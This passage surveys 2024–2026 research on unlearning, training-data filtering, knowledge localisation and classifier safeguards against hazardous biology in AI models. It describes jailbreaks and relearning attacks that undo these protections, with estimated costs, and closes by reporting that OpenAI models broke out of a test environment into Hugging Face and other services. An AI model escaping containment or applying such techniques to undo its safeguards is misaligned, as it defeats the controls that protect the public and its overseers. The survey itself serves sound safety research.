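Any customer can attack a model by writing prompts. Deeb and Roger report that handwritten prompts succeeded against the unlearning method RMU, even though it had resisted many automated attacks. Nobody can test every possible jailbreak, so a model that resists all the ones tried may still fail against a new one. For this reason, they recommend removing the knowledge as the safer target, though they accept that researchers may find a less demanding target that protects people well enough.

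A company with private weights therefore has reason to use suppression as one layer among several, and to measure how much effort it adds for an attacker who can only write prompts. It added little in the Microsoft study, but that study used a small model and invented biographies. Someone extracting a long technical procedure would need many correct answers in a row and would not know which answers were wrong, so a modest drop in reliability might matter more than it does for a question about a novelist's birthplace.

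### Methods that try to survive retraining

By 2026 some researchers were designing methods with these tests in mind. A model's activations vary a lot from one text to another along some directions and only slightly along others. *RepSelect* (2026) restricts its weight changes to the directions with little variation.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which introduces a similar method called MCU, explains this choice more clearly. The strongest directions follow a regular pattern that many texts share, so further training can easily rebuild whatever unlearning changed there. Retraining has much more trouble restoring the weaker directions, which lack that regularity.

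The RepSelect team compared methods under a fixed limit on how much each could disrupt the model's other abilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO and RMU reached that limit when they had hardly changed the probability of the answers they were meant to remove, and RepSelect removed the most. The team also tried to remove harmful tendencies rather than facts. On this task, the older methods matched RepSelect at first but gave almost no protection against retraining.

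They then tried to undo RepSelect's unlearning in several ways. Giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt recovered very little. They also simulated an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and concentrated the retraining on the same weak directions. The worst score over ten passes through the retraining data was no higher than 0.013, where lower is better. Reporting the worst score was a good choice because a real attacker would keep the version of the model that recovered the most.

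MCU's developers used Deeb and Roger's test and added a more severe one, in which the tester also had a copy of the model from before unlearning and trained the unlearned model to imitate its internal activations. A model treated with gradient ascent recovered almost all of its original accuracy. A model treated with an older method built to resist retraining recovered less, but still a noticeable amount, and MCU was the most robust. This is a useful stress test because the tester has much more help than a real attacker would. Nobody would carry out the attack in practice, since a person who has the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one.

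These results are better than those of earlier methods, and the developers looked harder for failures than was usual in 2024. But they were testing their own methods, and RepNoise, an earlier method built to resist harmful fine-tuning, failed when other researchers, Deeb and Roger, tested it on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. Deeb and Roger had to search a wider range of training settings than for other methods, but they raised the model's accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

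## What to remove and at what cost: the dual-use problem from 2025

Even a developer who could remove knowledge permanently would still have to decide which knowledge to remove. Barez and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this decision limits unlearning more than any weakness in the methods. They think unlearning suits privacy best, because a company can identify the records it has to delete, and they doubt that it can ever fully control what a model can do. Their paper reviews arguments and other people's results without new experiments, so some of its objections are much better supported than others.

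### Knowledge that serves both medicine and attack

An introductory virology course teaches that a virus can reproduce only inside a living cell, that it enters by attaching to certain molecules on the cell's surface, and that the immune system learns to recognise the virus by its outer proteins. Vaccine researchers need these facts, but so would someone who wanted to spread a disease, and a developer cannot remove them from a model for only one of these users.

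More advanced work overlaps in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by difficulty. The effect of a few known training examples is relatively easy to remove, and general knowledge spread over many documents is harder. Knowledge that can be safe or dangerous depending on context, which includes most of virology, is harder still. The danger depends on who is asking, what they want and what they already know, none of which is in the training data. A developer can label a document as virology but not as useful only to attackers, so a larger or cleaner forget set does not help.

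The objection is weaker in extreme cases. Complete instructions for a known weapon have few legitimate readers, so a developer could remove them with little loss. But they are a small part of what an attacker needs to know, and most of the rest is ordinary science. For this other knowledge, Barez and colleagues think developers need some form of access control, so that a security professional can get details of a software flaw that other people cannot. Unlearning alone can't do this, because everyone still uses the same weights and gets the same answers.

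### Harmless facts that combine

Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a date or a formula, may be fairly self-contained, while a capability combines many pieces, often from different fields. A model may therefore rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it still has. One of their examples is a model that uses basic programming concepts to work out how to exploit a security flaw.

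To prevent a model from working out what was removed, a developer would also have to remove the facts and skills that make this possible. For hacking, these include programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for. The problem gets worse as models get better at reasoning, since a better reasoner needs less to start from. It is less serious for facts that nobody can deduce, such as the result of a particular laboratory experiment, although a model may still use such a fact if someone gives it a document containing it.

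Developers are also unlikely to get the list of targets right the first time. Barez and colleagues compare this to designing rewards for an AI, where developers specify what to reward, the AI finds an unexpected way to earn the reward, and the developers revise the rule. Similarly, people will keep discovering new ways a harmful capability can appear, and developers will have to run unlearning again.

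### Side effects on other knowledge and other safeguards

The best-supported objection is that removal damages related knowledge. RMU, for example, lowered two models' introductory virology scores to about the level of guessing. Barez and colleagues explain that capabilities are distributed through a network, so changing the weights behind one can affect several others. They add that researchers do not fully understand how weights relate to concepts. The damage may also build up, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened. If each round removed 1% of a model's remaining usefulness, fifty rounds would leave about 60%.

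Unlearning can also interfere with other safety measures. A model that writes software should avoid putting security holes in its code, but it may fail to notice them if it no longer understands in detail how they work. The same knowledge helps it check code for other people, though it can often refuse a dangerous request without that knowledge.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model made to forget one way of producing a dangerous substance may find others that are harder to detect, and that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resist later changes. Either side effect would be serious, but both are speculative, since the paper gives no experiment demonstrating them.

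They also describe how unlearning could help other safeguards. Removing what a model knows about how companies train and test it might make its behaviour in tests more informative. This knowledge is also dual-use in a sense, since a model needs some of it to answer ordinary questions about AI.

### Keeping one subject and forgetting the rest

A developer who cannot list everything dangerous could list what the model is for. scasper had suggested in 2023 that developers might limit a model to the abilities its task requires, and Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried a method for doing so. It needs a retain set but no forget set. The model writes a large amount of varied text, which serves as a sample of everything it knows, and training makes it forget that text while teaching it the material to keep:

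total loss = λ × forget loss + (1 − λ) × retain loss

forget loss = average of log p(x) over texts the model writes itself

retain loss = average of −log p(x) over texts to keep

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives a text x, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The forget loss has the same form as in gradient ascent, but it has a minimum because the texts come from the model itself. It reaches this minimum when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, so that its predictions are no better than random guessing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is 0.001%.

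A model in that state produces gibberish, so Sasaki and colleagues added a check on its output. If the probabilities are close enough to equal, the system gives a fixed refusal instead.

They tested the method on four small open-weight models, with one to seven billion weights, keeping either medicine or mathematics. They asked the models harmful questions, both plainly and inside 20 kinds of jailbreak that the models had not been trained on. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded on one of the two sets of questions when medicine was the subject kept.

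| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on medicine only | Unlearning from 40,000 harmful examples | Exclusive unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

Fine-tuning on medicine alone made three of the four models easier to jailbreak. Exclusive unlearning avoided this, and the models it produced lost little medical ability. GPT-5 rated their answers to medical questions about as highly as those of the models fine-tuned on medicine alone.

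Sasaki and colleagues also looked at why ordinary unlearning let so many jailbreaks through. A jailbreak disguises a harmful question as something else, and inside the model the disguised question looks more like general conversation. Exclusive unlearning also removes general conversation, which ordinary unlearning leaves intact.

The method therefore greatly weakens the model outside the chosen subject. When the largest model kept only medicine, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, slightly below chance. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised products but advise against it for general assistants. They also found that fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks back to about 40%, and concluded that the method suppresses harmful abilities without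 fully erasing them.

The method also doesn't settle the dual-use problem. The models partly kept their ability to answer questions close to medicine, including those on health and biology, while the harmful questions in the test were far from medicine in the models' internal representations. General virology is much closer, so a medical model made this way would probably keep it, as doctors would want, and an attacker could then ask about it. The experiment is good evidence that a medical assistant can lose the ability to help with unrelated crimes, but we can learn little from it about biological weapons.

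### Safeguards around a closed model

A company that keeps its weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and control who uses it. Besides training the model to refuse, it can run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It can also relax the classifiers for users it has vetted. Anthropic has used all of these measures, and its experience shows that it is hard to decide what to block even when a company can adjust the safeguard at will.

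Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with protections narrowly focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution. It later explained, in a report quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic could no longer give the same assurance about its 2026 models, so it began to restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

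Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers, which was more awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery. Anthropic had expected complaints but considered the broad block better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

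In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a safety margin of questions that were very probably harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use the model for their research.

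Such a block can hold back useful research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using the company's own Mythos and Opus models for the kind of work done early in drug development, at a time when its most capable model blocked life-science research for customers. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply for advanced capabilities. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar split between approved researchers and everyone else, but Anthropic does this without unlearning, because blocked questions go to a weaker model that never had the stronger model's ability in biology.

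Classifiers have other advantages over removal. A company can correct a mistake in weeks without changing the main model, and it can see who is trying to get past the classifier. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had tried to use its models for biology that might help develop weapons. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. Unlearning leaves no such record, because the model gives a poor answer without flagging the request.

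However, classifiers can be fooled. The blogger thezvi comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources of testing. Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most of these people could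 hold open-ended conversations.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning, and finding suspicious exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the report's lower category of attacker. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them testing Anthropic's models for weaknesses.

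After finding the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, leaving 62 others. This is fairly reassuring about blatant requests, but less so about a patient attacker who asks for harmless pieces of information and combines them later, because each question would look like ordinary biology.

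Anthropic rates the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, with substantial uncertainty. thezvi finds this reasonable for now, and reports that the company's main worry about the mistake is that there may be other gaps, since one of this size could last almost a year. The same report gives 1 in 50 per decade as a high-end estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon. thezvi thinks this is too low for a high-end figure because the reasoning behind it is so uncertain.

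The gap is the best practical argument for removing knowledge from the weights. If Anthropic's models had really lost the most dangerous material, a wrong setting could not have exposed it. But the contractors used the same models as everyone else, so removing dual-use biology would also have taken it from the company's scientific customers. Removal therefore makes most sense for the small body of knowledge that hardly anyone needs for legitimate work, with classifiers and vetted access for the much larger body that many people need.

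### Who should draw the line

At present, AI companies mostly decide for their own models where one area ends and the other begins. They know best what the models can do, and they can change a rule quickly. But they lose customers when they block too much, while the public bears most of the risk when they block too little. Biologists know better what research needs, and governments may know more about who is trying to build weapons.

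Outside checks on the companies' decisions are weak. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning on chemical and biological risk, notes that the company let third parties examine a near-final version of the model for several other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of this one, though its own judgement relied largely on subjective evidence. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have ordered an external review of the August risk report but, according to thezvi, had not. The classifier gap strengthens the case for such reviews, because the classifiers had already been off for nine months when Anthropic published its previous risk assessment in February 2026.

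The choice of what to remove matters most for open-weight models. Anthropic changed where it drew the line for Fable 5 about two months after the launch, and it can do so again or make exceptions for a particular laboratory. But a developer who removes virology from an open-weight model decides for everyone who downloads it, and a vaccine laboratory that needs the knowledge will have to train it back in.

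## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training, 2025 to 2026

Unlearning had mostly turned out to hide knowledge, and a little further training often brought it back, so by 2025 several research teams were trying to stop models from learning hazardous material in the first place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Leaving a subject out at that stage should therefore affect a model more deeply than trying to repair it afterwards. An attacker cannot uncover a fact that the model never learned and has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data as well as computing time.

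The simplest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is to filter its training data. In 2023, scasper worried that this might leave models too ignorant for many uses. It was also unclear how well anyone could filter a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents, which is too many for people to read.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a large public test of data filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their full filter works in two stages:

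1. A language model reads research papers from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology texts and lists technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. A program then searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to contain hazardous material. Documents that score above a chosen threshold are left out.

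The keyword search is crude but takes very little compute. The classifier takes more, but it processes only the flagged documents and can keep harmless ones from being removed, such as a news story that happens to mention pathogens. Nearly all the hazardous examples from WMDP were scientific papers, so the team had another language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms.

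Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²², so filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak filter. They trained models on 500 billion tokens of general web text in the first phase, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material in the second. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter worked the same way in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, removing only 4.96% of documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

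These filters removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

### What the filtered models knew

The standard WMDP biology questions are a poor test, because a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

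| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly reduced general abilities, and the average score rose slightly with the weak filter. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately. The multiple-choice result is less clear. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from 24% to 14% with the strong filter, still well above zero. Some of that 14% may reflect skill at eliminating implausible options rather than knowledge of biology, since the advantage over guessing disappeared when the model could not compare the options.

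The unfiltered model was also weak. To save money, the team stopped training it once it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, whereas GPT-4 had scored 82% in 2024. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and the experiment cannot show how much hazardous knowledge a far more capable model would learn despite the filter.

### Resistance to further training

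Filtering was clearly better than methods applied after training only when someone tried to undo the protection. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Before any such attempt, circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when answers were scored separately.

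The team then measured tamper resistance, which is how much training, data and money it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights. They trained the models further on WMDP's hazardous biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking, and they did best in all but one case across the tampering tests.

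The contrast was even sharper when the team trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not change. People who download open-weight models routinely train them on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, including those with both protections, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

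How much this weakness matters depends on what the documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find a dangerous document for the model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could still help by explaining the document or applying it to the reader's problem. A company with private weights could even benefit from this weakness by filtering its model and giving only vetted users a database of dual-use research to use with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but recommends other safeguards alongside it, partly because users can supply dangerous documents and partly because nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities.

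The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

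Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, while a technical fact comes from a few documents that a developer can remove.

### Filtering words instead of documents

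Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards the harmless text around it, and a short dangerous passage is easy to miss in a long, otherwise harmless document. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, for example.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep it out while preserving biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, which the researchers then handled by either loss masking or removal. In loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them.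 Removal also replaces each marked token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the words.

Filtering tokens damaged biology ability less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability, and the difference grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their written answers could be fluent but nonsensical. For example, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

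Rathi and Radford also tested an old objection to filtering training data, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably more refusals of ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to refuse questions containing words it had never been trained on. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions on infectious disease but answer questions on neurology.

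When the researchers trained the models further on medical text, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU to match the unfiltered model. The document-filtering model needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking, though the two studies used different models, subjects and measures.

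Token filtering relies on a classifier to identify which tokens to remove. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns other material somewhat less well.

### Gathering the knowledge in one place

Knowledge localisation depends less on perfect labels than leaving hazardous documents out does. The developer trains the network on these documents in a way that concentrates their content in one part of it, then removes that part.

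*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique behind most of this work. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list showing how each of the model's weights should change to improve its predictions. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and treated those that mentioned forests or trees as the forget set. They added neurons to the model, directed what it learned from chosen words in these stories to the added neurons, and deleted those neurons at the end. A little training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

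Localisation may have an advantage over simply filtering out the documents labelled as hazardous, because related knowledge can gather in the chosen place even when nobody has labelled it. Cloud and colleagues found this effect and call it absorption. They trained another model so that what it learned from predicting the word "California" went mostly to a single position in its internal activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position. In the experiment with the children's stories, localisation removed the forget set better than filtering did when the researchers had labelled only some of it.

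Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. They reserve a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge and divide the training text into three groups. Text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved part. They switch the reserved part off while training on text labelled harmless, so the model learns to work without it. Uncertain text trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

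To test the method on missed labels, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest was tiny.

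In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Localisation kept more knowledge of those neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but the model learned everything else as if it had about 5% less computing power.

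One training run can also produce two models. The developer can save a complete copy for approved researchers, then delete the reserved part and give everyone else the reduced version.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network, next to a large core:

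layer output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns only some of the time. In the main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run could in principle serve 16 kinds of user, whereas data filtering would need a separate model for each. A developer could also delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest as an open-weight model.

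Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio to measure what was left after they switched a module off. The ratio is the amount of training an ordinary model needs to predict text on a subject equally well, divided by that model's full training. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. GRAM did better, but its ratio was still far from zero. Much of the skill needed to predict the text of a virology paper is general skill with English and scientific writing, which the model is supposed to keep, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much virology knowledge remains.

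In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM performed similarly to data filtering, and both methods removed the chosen subjects more thoroughly as models grew. The researchers tested recovery of the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited attack. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Localisation also does not determine which knowledge is too dangerous to share, since a fact equally relevant to vaccine and weapons research has no obvious module.

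### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Some of the models most relevant to biological risk are trained on biological sequences rather than human language. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Scientists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some already filter the training data. ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins, and the Evo 2 team, which trained its model on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

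Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well data filtering works and how long its effects last. They trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a public collection of almost 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the collection. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the collection.

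Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. One test scored how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the score rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Larger filtered models therefore got better at biology in general but could not make up for most of the missing virology. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, as did Rathi and Radford.

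Proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the damage. On proteins from some other virus families, the largest filtered model ranked mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. None of their tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm.

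They then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had removed, and checked when each one caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. They measured the computing this took in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The 3-billion-weight model needed the most, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during the extra training.

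To turn this into money, they assumed that the work would run on an H100, a specialised AI chip that can do at most 989 × 10¹² operations a second. Real training never reaches the maximum, so they assumed 34% of it, or about 336 × 10¹² a second. They put the rent at $4 an hour. For the upper estimate:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (336 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours

20 hours × $4 ≈ $80

The same calculation gives these costs for three of the model sizes:

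| Model size | Computing needed to recover | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 14–22 minutes | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 3.4–3.8 hours | $14–15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

Recovering the knowledge takes more resources in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging, because their larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the knowledge. The two experiments are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

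### Strong resistance for less than $100

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip, or 34 chip-hours in total. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four training runs and allow about 10 chip-hours for a single full run, which costs $50 at $5 per chip-hour. A separate calculation supports this reading. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or roughly ten hours at the speed assumed for the protein models.

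The estimate is compatible with the original claim of strong resistance, which was relative to other methods. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining, but those methods could be undone with very little training. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the model was originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues said this was "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

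Maiwald and colleagues treat the end of those 10,000 steps as the point where the model had recovered its lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of training the model had resisted. If the model had not fully recovered by then, full recovery would cost more. But ten times as much training would still cost only about $500, so computing costs alone will not stop a determined attacker.

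Developers can make removed knowledge harder to recover by adding unlearning to pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data but kept some of the most clearly medical ones for unlearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on these documents, which made it worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to badly damage a finished model, but here it did little general damage, perhaps because ordinary training kept rebuilding the model's other abilities. In a model with about a billion weights, recovering the lost medical ability took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone and 150,000 after filtering followed by RMU.

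That is a twentyfold improvement, and it grew with model size. It is still tiny in absolute terms, because a single H100 would process 2.09 million tokens in less than a minute at the speed assumed above. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within small budgets.

All these prices leave out the cost of data and skill. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to train a language model, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people would have neither. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to make and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than its fairly harmless substitutes. Much of that money went on writing test questions, which an attacker would not need, so the figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. Nobody has measured how good the data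 must be for the attack to work.

Filtering should therefore protect best where the removed material is scarce or takes an expert to recognise. For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public, so computing makes up a larger share of the cost of undoing a filter. But when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, their models got worse mostly at those families, which suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to become good at it. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore make a filter harder to undo, even after the model's weights are public.

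## Monitoring and restriction in practice, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 AI control was a research proposal about how to use a model that might be hostile. By 2026 AI companies needed something like it for everyday work, because they were giving AI agents tasks that lasted many hours, with access to tools, code and sometimes the internet. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that language models now commonly review agents' actions, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The aim is to block harmful actions before they do damage. The researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models before release.

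OpenAI relies on three kinds of safeguard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Monitoring helps the company notice and respond to worrying behaviour, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures limit what a system can reach or affect. In the summer of 2026 a series of accidents during testing showed weaknesses in all three.

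### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside the test environment (Сизов, *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету*, 2026).

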